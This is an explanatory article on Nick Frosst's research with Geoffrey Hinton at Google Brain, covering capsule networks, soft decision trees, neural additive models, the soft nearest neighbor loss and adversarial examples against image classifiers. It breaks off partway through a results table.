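# Nick Frosst's Google Brain research on interpretability and adversarial robustness

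## Who is Nick Frosst, and what did he work on at Google Brain?

Nicholas (Nick) Frosst is a Canadian computer scientist and a co-founder of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments. Before Cohere, he worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, in the Toronto lab of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research. Neural networks are programs that learn a task by adjusting many internal weights to fit examples. Between 2017 and 2020, Frosst and Hinton co-wrote papers on two weaknesses of these networks: people cannot easily tell why a network gave a particular answer, and small, deliberate changes to an input can often make it give a wrong one. Their experiments used small models that sort images, board-game positions or short lists of measurements into classes. None involved a language model, so the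 experiments did not test the kind of system Cohere now sells.

### Career

Frosst received his bachelor's degree in 2016, according to the University of Toronto's *Startup launched by U of T alumni helps companies' computers talk* (2021). He studied computer science and cognitive science, and has no master's degree or doctorate. In his second year, he worked at a Toronto board-game café, where a conversation with a customer about the computability of a game led to a research assistant job with John Tsotsos, a professor at York University. The University of Toronto's *How one U of T alumnus went from slinging drinks in undergrad*, a profile from autumn 2018, also includes Frosst's account of how he met Hinton. He was working for Google in Waterloo and spending some of his time in Toronto when he introduced himself. By then Hinton's team had ten people.

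Several biographies call Frosst Hinton's first hire. One from the University of Toronto calls him Hinton's "first employee at Google Brain's Toronto lab", and the host who introduced him in the Canada School of Public Service's *GC Data Conference 2026 Fireside Chat* (2026) used almost the same words, which suggests a common source, probably Frosst's own biography. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to "regulations with teeth"* more cautiously calls him "one of Hinton's first hires" and dates his time at the lab from 2016 to 2020.

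Frosst told The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, that "we started Cohere in 2019". But according to a December 2023 Canadian Press report on iNFOnews, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang started the company in 2019 and Frosst joined them in 2020, which fits the date he left Google. In a May 2026 Maclean's interview, *Can AI Do Good?*, he said that he did not expect the current kind of language model to lead to artificial general intelligence.

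### The papers and his part in them

Frosst is first author of three papers from the group. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network's answers. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) tried to detect doctored images by having the network reconstruct them. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) measured how much different classes mix in a network's internal representations.

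He shares first authorship of a fourth paper, *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019), with Yao Qin, then at the University of California, San Diego. It extended the DARCCC method. Its sequel, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), built a stronger version of the defense, with Qin as sole first author. Frosst is also second author of *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which introduced a working capsule network. All the detection work builds on that paper, which he described in the 2018 profile as Sara Sabour's project. The conference venues below come from the *Frosst, Nicholas* page of ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications.

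| Year and venue | Paper | Authors, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, preprint | *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* | Frosst, Hinton | Can a tree that people can follow learn from a network's answers? |
| 2017, NeurIPS | *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* | Sabour, Frosst, Hinton | Can a network recognize an object from the way its parts fit together? |
| 2018, ICLR | *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* | Hinton, Sabour, Frosst | Does a capsule design with a different routing method cope better with new viewpoints? |
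| 2018, preprint | *DARCCC* | Frosst, Sabour, Hinton | Does a bad redrawing of the input expose an attack? |
| 2019, ICML | *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* | Frosst, Papernot, Hinton | How mixed are the classes in each layer, and can mixing them help? |
| 2020, ICLR | *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images* | Qin and Frosst (equal), Sabour, Raffel, Cottrell, Hinton | Does detection still work against an attacker who knows about it? |
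| 2020, preprint | *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* | Qin, Frosst, Raffel, Cottrell, Hinton | Can a defense push attackers into drawing the class they want to fake? |
| 2021, NeurIPS | *Neural Additive Models* | Agarwal, Melnick, Frosst, Zhang, Lengerich, Caruana, Hinton | Can a network stay readable by treating each input feature separately? |

### Classifiers and the images they learned from

Most of the models in these papers are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits takes a grid of pixel brightnesses as input and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. The hidden layers lie between the input and the output. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and passes it through a simple function. The list of numbers a layer computes is its representation of the input. Training uses gradient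 descent, which adjusts the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the error on labeled examples.

Frosst and Hinton explained why a trained neural network is hard to interpret. Researchers can work out which inputs activate a unit in the first hidden layer and how a unit in the last one affects the output, but neither is easy for units in the layers between. The representation is also distributed, meaning that a unit's effect depends on what all the other units in its layer are doing, so studying units one at a time reveals little.

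The experiments repeatedly use four public image collections. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST copies its format with pictures of shoes, shirts and other clothing. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has digits cropped from photographs of buildings, often with parts of the neighboring digits in the frame. CIFAR-10 has small color photographs in ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. Guessing would give about 10 percent accuracy on any of them. The table lists the accuracies that Sabour and colleagues, Frosst and colleagues and, in 2020, Qin and colleagues reported for the group's own capsule networks on unaltered test images.

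| Dataset | Image size | Training / test images | Capsule network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, gray | 60,000 / 10,000 | 99.4–99.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28, gray | 60,000 / 10,000 | 90.4% |
| SVHN | 32×32, color | 73,257 / 26,032 | 89.0–96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, color | 50,000 / 10,000 | 89.4–92.6% |

The ranges mostly reflect different network designs. The first two rows give the best comparison of difficulty because the DARCCC experiments used the same architecture for both. The capsule model got 0.6 percent of the digits wrong and 9.6 percent of the clothes. All four collections were small even at the time compared with ImageNet, then the main benchmark for image recognition, which has more than a million training photographs in a thousand classes.

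### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. If a classifier $f$ correctly labels an image $x$ as $y$, so that $f(x)=y$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta)\neq y$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one chosen class $t$, so that $f(x+\delta)=t$.

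A "small" change is often defined by a limit on how much any single pixel can change. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used a limit of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. On SVHN they allowed 16. For MNIST, the limit in the 2019 paper was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large add gray speckle that is easy to see, but people still read the digit correctly.

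To find $\delta$, the attacker holds the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the error or the score of the target class, whereas training changes the weights to lower the error. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every pixel by the full amount allowed in the direction that helps the attack. Stronger methods, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps and bring the image back within the allowed limit after each one. Qin and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST in 2019, and an untargeted PGD attack changed the answer on 99 to 100 percent of images for all three.

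How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute these directions exactly. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, so they usually train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the same images also fool the target. Qin and colleagues gave their black-box attackers the target's architecture, which is generous. A defense-aware attack also accounts for the defense. If a detector flags images that fail some test, the attacker searches for a change that fools the classifier and passes the test. A defense hasn't been tested seriously until it has been tested against attackers who know about it. Qin and colleagues cited a 2019 detector that caught 99 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10 when its creators tested it, but less than 2 percent when other researchers designed an attack to evade it.

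### The 2019 Montréal talk

Frosst gave his own account of this contest in a keynote at the Re•Work Deep Learning Summit in Montréal, which the AI news site Synced covered in *Google Brain's Nicholas Frosst on Adversarial Examples and Emotional Responses*. He began with red and green dots on a plane. In two dimensions, anyone can draw the line where a classifier changes its answer and see where the classifier makes mistakes. An image has thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value, so nobody can see the boundary.

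When adversarial examples appeared, he said, "a lot of people freaked out". Someone would present a defense, someone else would break it, and the cycle would start again. Researchers then stopped trying to classify doctored images correctly and tried only to detect them, but the same cycle followed.

He also made fun of what he called the field's "emotional response". A common worry was that an attacker might alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car wouldn't stop, but Frosst pointed out that anyone who wanted that result "could just take the stop sign down". This is a fair point about that scenario, since removing a sign takes no technical skill. It is weaker for attacks on purely digital systems, such as a filter for uploaded images, where the attacker has no similar physical shortcut.

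Frosst was less concerned with security than with what he saw as the underlying mistake, assuming that a model trained on one distribution of data would behave the same way on other data. He wanted networks that "behave in the way we think they're going to behave". He therefore came to Montréal with a proposal called deflection, which means forcing the attacker to produce an image that people also see as the target class. If the network classifies an altered 4 as a 9 only once it looks like a 9 to people too, it has not made a strange mistake. He used a capsule network to deflect attacks.

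### How a capsule network works

The standard image classifier of the time was the convolutional network. It applies the same small feature detectors across the whole picture, and each detector outputs a single number for how strongly its feature is present. In the University of Toronto profile, Frosst used the example of a cat to explain the drawback. One unit may respond to an eye, another to an ear and another to a tail, but the top-level cat unit adds up their responses without using the relationship between the parts, so a jumble of cat parts can score well as a cat.

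Sabour and colleagues replaced the single numbers with vectors. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint output is a vector, that is, an arrow with a length and a direction. The length stands for the probability that a thing is present, and the direction stands for its properties, such as position, size, tilt or stroke thickness (its "pose", loosely speaking). A probability cannot exceed 1, so each capsule squashes its total input $\mathbf{s}$ into an output $\mathbf{v}$ by the rule

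$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}{1+\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}\,\frac{\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}.$$

An input of length 0.1 comes out at about 0.01, and one of length 10 at about 0.99, with the direction unchanged.

The lower capsules stand for parts and the upper ones for wholes. A procedure that the paper calls routing by agreement decides which part belongs to which whole:

1. Each lower capsule $i$ multiplies its output $\mathbf{u}_i$ by a learned matrix $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$. The product, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}=\mathbf{W}_{ij}\mathbf{u}_i$, is a prediction of the pose of the whole that upper capsule $j$ stands for. From the slant of one stroke, for instance, the network can predict the slant of the digit.
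2. At first each lower capsule divides its output equally among all the upper capsules. Its shares, $c_{ij}$, always sum to 1.
3. Each upper capsule adds up the predictions that reach it, weighted by those shares, so $\mathbf{s}_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$, and squashes the sum into its output $\mathbf{v}_j$.
4. The network compares each prediction with that output by their scalar product, which is large when the two arrows are long and point the same way. A large value raises the lower capsule's share for that upper capsule and lowers its other shares. Then step 3 runs again.

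Three rounds of routing were enough. Predictions that agree add up to a long vector, while predictions that point in different directions partly cancel, so an upper capsule becomes active only when its parts imply the same pose. The network recalculates the shares for every image, but the matrices stay fixed after training.

In the MNIST version, 1,152 lower capsules feed ten upper capsules, one for each digit, and the network picks the digit whose arrow is longest. Training pushes the length of the correct digit's arrow above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1.

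The last component is a second, smaller network that redraws the input. During training it receives only the 16 numbers in the correct digit's capsule, with the other nine capsules set to zero, and must reproduce the original image from them. Its errors are added to the training loss with a weight of 0.0005. Sabour and colleagues added this network to make the capsules carry more information about the digit. They could also change one of the 16 numbers and see how the drawing changed. One number almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled the thickness of the stroke or the size of the loop in a 6. On a new image, the network redraws the input from the winning capsule. The later papers turned this class-conditional reconstruction into a detector.

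On MNIST the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 percent, against 0.39 percent for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. Routing alone does not explain the gain, because without the redrawing network three rounds of routing gave 0.35 percent and one round gave 0.34, a difference well within the noise. Routing mattered more for pairs of overlapping digits, where the error was 5.2 percent with three rounds, 7.5 percent with one, and 8.1 percent for a convolutional network. The capsule network was also more accurate on digits stretched or rotated in ways absent from its training, classifying 79 percent correctly against 66 percent for a convolutional network.

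Capsule networks did less well on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of seven misclassified 10.6 percent of the images, about the same as convolutional networks when researchers first tried them on the dataset. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* attributes this partly to the images' backgrounds. A capsule network does best when it can account for everything in a picture, and photographs contain too much clutter for a network of reasonable size to model. "Until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it," Hinton told the audience when he presented the work in Toronto in 2017, according to the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*.

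## Can a readable model replace a neural network?

Frosst and Hinton thought researchers should stop trying to explain a classifier through its hidden units, partly because networks use distributed representations. They also argued that a deep network can make reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak statistical patterns. Some of those patterns are accidents of the training set, and nothing in the network separates them from the real ones, so even someone who knew what every unit did wouldn't know which patterns to trust.

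A decision tree is much easier to follow than a neural network. Each inner node tests the input, the result decides which branch to take, and the leaf at the end gives the class. A short list of tests therefore explains any answer. But trees usually do worse than networks on new data, because the nodes near the bottom are fitted to only a small share of the training examples and pick up their quirks. Frosst and Hinton proposed training a good network, training a tree to copy its answers, and then using the tree in the network's place.

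Researchers began copying neural networks with decision trees around 1990, according to a survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022). One early method, TREPAN, had the network label artificial examples and then chose the branching tests that most increased fidelity, the share of test examples on which tree and network agree. Frosst and Hinton instead used distillation, in which a student model is trained to copy the output probabilities of a teacher model. An ordinary label for a handwritten digit is just "3", but a trained network might give 90 percent to 3 and 9 percent to 8, so the student also learns that this 3 looks a bit like an 8.

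### How a soft decision tree works

An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right. A tiny change to a test usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the route, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. A soft decision tree takes each branch with a probability instead. Inner node $i$ has a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$, with one weight for every number in the input, and a bias $b_i$. The probability of going right is

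$$p_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i+b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ pushes the branch probability closer to 0 or 1. The probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$, is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to that leaf. Frosst and Hinton called the leaves "bigots" because each one holds a distribution over the classes, $Q^\ell$, that stays the same for every input once training ends.

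Suppose a two-level tree has to tell a 3 from an 8. For one image, the weighted sum plus bias is 0.41 at the root, 2.2 at the left node and 0.2 at the right node. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities of going right are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.55.

| Path to leaf | Leaf's distribution | Path probability, $\beta=1$ | Path probability, $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 50% "3", 50% "8" | 0.04 | 0.00 |
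| left, right | 90% "3", 10% "8" | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| right, left | 10% "3", 90% "8" | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| right, right | 20% "3", 80% "8" | 0.33 | 0.65 |

With $\beta=1$, the second leaf is the most probable, and it gives the answer 3 with 90 percent confidence. The average over the four leaves, weighted by path probability, gives 56 percent to 8. The two methods disagree because the right half of the tree has more total probability but divides it between two leaves. With $\beta=5$, the last leaf dominates and both methods answer 8.

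Frosst and Hinton found that averaging the predictions of all the leaves was marginally more accurate than using only the most probable leaf. They chose the single leaf because its prediction can be explained by the filters along one path and the turn taken at each, whereas an average depends on every filter in the tree.

Training compares each leaf's distribution with a target distribution $T$. The loss printed in the paper is

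$$L(\mathbf{x})=-\log\Big(\sum_{\ell}P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\sum_k T_k\log Q^\ell_k\Big).$$

This can't be right. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. The accompanying text describes the cross entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability, which would be

$$L(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_{\ell}P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\sum_k T_k\log Q^\ell_k.$$

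If the target for the image above is 10 percent 3 and 90 percent 8, the bracketed expression in the printed version is −0.98, which has no real logarithm. The corrected loss is 0.98, and about three quarters of it comes from the leaf that favors 3. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by routing the image away from that leaf or by changing the leaf's distribution. The extra logarithm is probably a mistake in the write-up, since a program that computed it would have failed.

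The loss alone didn't train good trees. Some nodes got stuck sending nearly everything down one branch, where $\sigma$ is almost flat and the gradient almost zero. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unbalanced nodes:

$$C=-\lambda\sum_i\big[0.5\log\alpha_i+0.5\log(1-\alpha_i)\big],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the average share of its inputs that node $i$ sends right and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A node that splits its inputs evenly contributes $0.69\lambda$, and one that splits them 99 to 1 contributes $2.31\lambda$. An even split makes less sense far down the tree, where a node may have only two classes left to separate, in unequal numbers. They therefore halved the strength of the penalty with each level. Lower nodes also see fewer examples in each training batch, so they estimated $\alpha_i$ there from a running average over more batches. Both changes improved accuracy.

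### What distillation gained

Frosst and Hinton compared trees trained directly on the data with trees distilled from a network. For MNIST, they trained the distilled trees on targets that combined the true labels with the network's predictions. The Connect4 dataset contains positions from the board game, and the model must predict whether the first player wins, loses or ties. The Letter dataset describes printed capital letters using simple numerical measurements.

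| Dataset | Tree depth | Trained directly | Distilled | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported | unknown |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) | 17% |

Distillation improved the soft tree's accuracy in every test, but the MNIST tree still made four times as many errors as the neural network it was distilled from. On Connect4, an earlier tree of the same depth, trained by gradient descent, had reached 76.50 percent accuracy. The soft tree beat that even without distillation, so distillation accounts for only part of its lead.

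On the Letter dataset, distillation lost most of the teacher's advantage. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives some reason to expect results like this. Neural networks can represent far more functions than small trees can, so there is no reason to expect an arbitrary network to have a useful simple copy. Boix-Adserà proved that an efficient algorithm can extract a tree if the network already computes one implicitly and its internal representation contains the tree's intermediate steps in a simple, linear form. The algorithm uses the network's hidden units to find the tree, an approach Frosst and Hinton had recommended abandoning.

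### How readable is the tree?

Frosst and Hinton used pictures of the trees' filters to support their claim that the trees are readable. In a depth-4 MNIST tree, one of the lowest nodes only had to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter responds to the two areas of the image where extra strokes would close the open ends of a 3 and make it an 8. In the Connect4 tree, the root separates games with pieces along the edges of the board from those with pieces in the center. They took this as a small discovery that the game seems to develop differently in the two cases.

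Both examples are easy to understand, but they are favorable ones. The MNIST picture comes from a tree with 15 filters, and Frosst and Hinton don't report its accuracy. The tree that reached 96.76 percent had depth 8 and therefore 255 filters. Explaining one of its answers takes eight filters of 784 weights each, or 6,272 numbers. A person can look at eight pictures, but Frosst and Hinton didn't test whether people would understand the decision or could predict the next one. They also focused on inputs with a spatial layout because these are easy to draw, and they showed no filters for the Letter dataset.

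The explanation also describes the tree's reasoning, which matches the network's only if the network happens to reason the same way. Frosst and Hinton wrote that the tree "works in a completely different way". The two also sometimes give different answers, and their accuracies on MNIST imply that they disagree on between 2.5 and 4 percent of the test images. The difference can be much larger in harder problems. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that controls a simulated power grid into an ordinary tree with 100 leaves, and the tree chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3 percent of test situations. This mismatch is a serious objection to using a tree to audit a network that stays in service, but not to using the tree as the classifier, as Frosst and Hinton intended.

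In the doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) explains why soft trees are harder to read than ordinary ones. An ordinary node tests one feature against a threshold, such as whether a customer is older than 26. A soft node tests a weighted sum of all the features (an "oblique" split), and people have trouble following explanations that involve more than three dimensions. A soft tree also sends each input down every path to some degree. Using only the most probable leaf, as Frosst and Hinton did, makes a single answer easier to explain, but Marton notes that the tree as a whole is no easier to understand.

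This criticism applies best to tables of named measurements. A single pixel of a photograph means little, so a tree that tested single pixels would hardly be more readable than one whose filters people can view as pictures. But people most often want readable models for tables, where the soft tree has simpler competitors. Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, tested soft trees of depth three on seven medical datasets. He measured how well each model ranked patients with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The soft trees averaged 0.87, ordinary trees of the same depth averaged 0.83, and logistic regression, which has just one weight per feature, averaged 0.88.

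### Turning soft trees into hard ones

One way around the problem is to train a soft tree and then convert it into an ordinary, "hard" one. Much of this work is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the feature with the largest weight at each node, compares it with a threshold, and keeps only the best action at each leaf. In its study with people, participants rated the resulting hard trees and rule lists as more helpful than a neural network and worked more efficiently with them. This is evidence for hard trees rather than soft ones, and a good soft tree can perform much worse after conversion.

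In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance soft trees lose when they are converted to hard ones. In the CartPole task, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart, soft trees reached the maximum score of 500. After conversion by the method of Silva and colleagues, the average score was 128. In a pendulum swing-up task, where a perfect score is zero, the score fell from −310 to −1,343. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) likewise warn that the hard version can perform much worse than the soft one.

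The CartPole result is limited evidence about the 2017 method, because Marton and colleagues trained these soft trees directly on the task, without a teacher network. The conversion also discarded three of the four weights at every node, along with the soft probabilities. Ordinary trees distilled from a neural network did much better on the same task, scoring 446 at depth five and 476 at depth eight. Marton and colleagues also used the comparison to promote a rival method, which trains a hard tree from the start and scored 500.

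Keeping all the weights avoids most of the loss in accuracy, at least on a simple problem. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, trained soft trees on artificial data with two features and four classes, then made each branch all-or-nothing but kept the weighted sums. When the branches stayed fairly soft throughout training, the conversion reduced accuracy from 90.35 to 83.10 percent. When the branches were gradually sharpened during training, which amounts to raising $\beta$, accuracy fell only from 91.85 to 91.80 percent. The converted tree still has oblique splits, so much of the readability problem remains.

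### Heat pumps and bridges

Engineers have adopted soft trees because a utility or a public agency may have to justify what its software does. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distilled a network that ran a heat pump in a simulated house. The network's inputs were the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. They added nodes to the tree one at a time, wherever it differed most from the network, rather than fixing its shape in advance. With enough nodes, these lopsided trees came closer to the network's performance than full trees of the same size. They claimed better interpretability because they assumed that trees with fewer nodes are easier to read, but they didn't test this with people. Daikin, which makes heat pumps, funded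 the work.

Moayyedi and Yang applied their method to maintaining steel bridge girders, again in simulation. They trained the soft tree directly by reinforcement learning. In the test with two features, the tree had 63 inner nodes and 445 parameters before simplification, and they described the interpretability of both this tree and a neural network of similar size as "little to none".

For the bridges they started with a much larger soft tree, of 9,216 parameters. During training they penalized large weights, which pushed many of them toward zero, and afterwards they made the branches hard and removed every node that no longer mattered. One split remained. If $s_1$ is the share of the girders in the best condition and $s_2$ the share in the second best, the rule is to repair when

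$$5.72\,s_1-0.663\,s_2\le 3.88,$$

and otherwise to do routine maintenance. In practice this means repairing once less than about 70 percent is in the best condition. An inspector can check that rule, argue with it or add to it. Its average lifetime cost was 1,594 units, compared with 1,541 for the neural network and 1,577 for the full soft tree.

Here, a readable model replaced a network at about 3 percent more cost. But pruning made the model readable, and this was possible because a very simple rule happened to be nearly as good as a complicated one. Nothing suggests that a single split could also recognize handwriting. The simulation also assumed the costs and effects of repairs, and Moayyedi and Yang caution against using the rule on real bridges until their owners have checked those assumptions. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) tries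 another kind of readable student, using networks built from logical operations instead of trees.

### Neural additive models

Frosst also co-wrote a paper on a different approach, which restricts the network itself so that no copy is necessary. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train one small network $f_i$ for each input feature $x_i$ and add up the outputs:

$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_K(x_K).$$

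For a yes-or-no question, another function turns the score into a probability. Since each small network receives only one feature, a plot of its output shows everything the model does with that feature. Together, the plots describe the model exactly. However, this design can't represent interactions between features, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients.

The additive model predicted deaths in intensive care almost as well as an unrestricted network, scoring 0.830 (1 is perfect) against 0.832, while logistic regression scored 0.791. The gap was larger for California house prices, where the additive model's error was 14 percent higher than an unrestricted network's. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a model on data about which criminal defendants reoffended. Its curve for race assigned Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian ones, and they suggested that users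 could correct this by setting the curve to zero.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urge caution in calling such models interpretable. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by centering each curve on zero, but correlated features are a harder problem because one can stand in for another. In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues fitted models to two different sets of three features. The errors were nearly the same, 0.528 and 0.539, but the explanations differed. The plots show exactly how one model works, but an equally accurate model might have different plots. This also weakens the proposed correction for race, since part of the effect of race may appear in the curves of correlated features.

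## What does the soft nearest neighbor loss measure, and does mixing classes help?

Frosst and Hinton had advised against explaining a network through its hidden units, because a unit means little by itself. Two years later, in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton studied whole layers instead. An image's representation in a layer can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. They asked whether images of the same class lie close together in that space or mix with images of other classes, and they called this mixing entanglement. They measured entanglement in ordinary classifiers, then tried training a network to mix its classes.

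### How the loss works

Take a batch of $b$ examples, where $x_i$ is the representation of example $i$ in some layer and $y_i$ is its class. Suppose each point picks one other point at random as its neighbor and strongly favors points nearby. The soft nearest neighbor loss is low when points usually pick neighbors of their own class:

$$\ell_{sn}(x,y,T)=-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}.$$

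The numerator sums over the other points in the same class as $i$, and the denominator sums over all the other points. The fraction is therefore the probability that a neighbor sampled for $i$ belongs to its class. The temperature $T$ controls how quickly a point's influence fades with distance.

The idea of random neighbors comes from Goldberger, Hinton and colleagues (2004), who used it to learn a linear transformation of the data for nearest-neighbor classification, where the closest training examples vote on the label. Salakhutdinov and Hinton's *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure* (2007) replaced the linear transformation with a neural network that reduced each MNIST digit to 30 numbers. Classifying test digits by a vote among their three nearest neighbors then gave an error rate of 1.00 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine,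 a leading method at the time.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton tried two training objectives, the sum of the probabilities of picking a neighbor of the right class and the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The 2019 loss is the logarithmic version with its sign reversed and a temperature added. Salakhutdinov and Hinton had found that version slightly worse and suspected that it penalized outliers too heavily. A point far from the rest of its class has a probability near zero, and the logarithm of that probability is a large negative number.

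Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 4, show what the temperature does. Each point's closest neighbor belongs to its own class if the classes run AABB, and to the other class if they run ABAB.

| Temperature | Loss for AABB | Loss for ABAB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Minimum over all temperatures | approaches 0 | approaches log 3, about 1.10 |

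At a very high temperature, every other point is equally likely to be chosen, so the one other point in the same class is chosen with probability 1/3 and the arrangement hardly matters. At a low temperature, only the closest points count. The loss then falls toward zero for AABB but rises for ABAB, where it is lowest when the choice is completely random.

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton removed the arbitrary choice of temperature by using the lowest loss that any temperature gives. (Their formula has "arg min", which would return the temperature itself, but the text describes the minimum loss.) In practice, they searched for the best temperature by gradient descent from a fixed starting value. Scaling the whole representation doesn't change the minimum loss, because the best temperature changes to match. The minimum loss also has a ceiling, which is about log 10, or 2.3, for a large batch divided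 evenly among ten classes.

The loss can be low even when a class forms several separate clusters. Sevens with a crossbar could lie far from sevens without one, and the loss would still be low if both clusters contained only sevens.

### Which layers keep the classes apart?

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections around groups of layers, on CIFAR-10. Entanglement stayed level or rose through the first three blocks of layers and fell only in the final one, although a classifier might be expected to separate the classes a little more at each layer. Within the final block, entanglement first dropped sharply in every layer during training, then rose again in all but the last layer, where it kept falling.

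They concluded that the earlier layers learn features that several classes share, while the last layers separate the classes. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a layer that detects wheels would place some cars near some trucks. But in a smaller network trained on MNIST, entanglement fell in every layer. They thought this was probably because the digits are already fairly easy to separate as raw pixels.

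The labels in the formula can stand for any grouping. The same paper used "real" and "synthetic" as the two classes to measure how well a generator's images mixed with real ones. A generator trained directly to maximize this mixing produced realistic digits, but the method failed on CIFAR-10, where distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows.

### Rewarding a network for mixing classes

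The obvious way to use the loss in a classifier is to minimize it, so that the classes move apart. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton did the opposite in the hidden layers. For a network with $k$ layers, where $f^i(x)$ is the representation in layer $i$, they minimized

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ell'_{sn}\big(f^i(x),y\big),\qquad \alpha<0.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification error, and $\ell'_{sn}$ is the soft nearest neighbor loss at its best temperature. Because $\alpha$ is negative, more entanglement lowers the total loss. The entanglement term doesn't apply to the final layer, which still has to separate the classes.

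Pursuing these two seemingly conflicting goals makes the network's task harder, as many regularizers do on purpose. Regularizers are methods to stop a network from memorizing its training examples. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton argued that if each class forms a tight cluster, the network may behave inconsistently on an input outside every cluster. Mixing classes should make the hidden layers group images by other kinds of similarity, which the final layer can then use.

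Salakhutdinov and Hinton also tried a similar idea in the 2007 work. They trained a network to encode each digit as 50 numbers, using only 30 of them to group the digits by class. The other 20 could encode features such as slant and stroke thickness. The error rate with three nearest neighbors was 0.97 percent. Their network kept class information separate from these features, whereas the 2019 reward mixes the two in the same layer.

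The reward raised average test accuracy on all three datasets with usable averages:

| Dataset | Runs | Without reward | With reward | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.82% | 99.16% | 29% |
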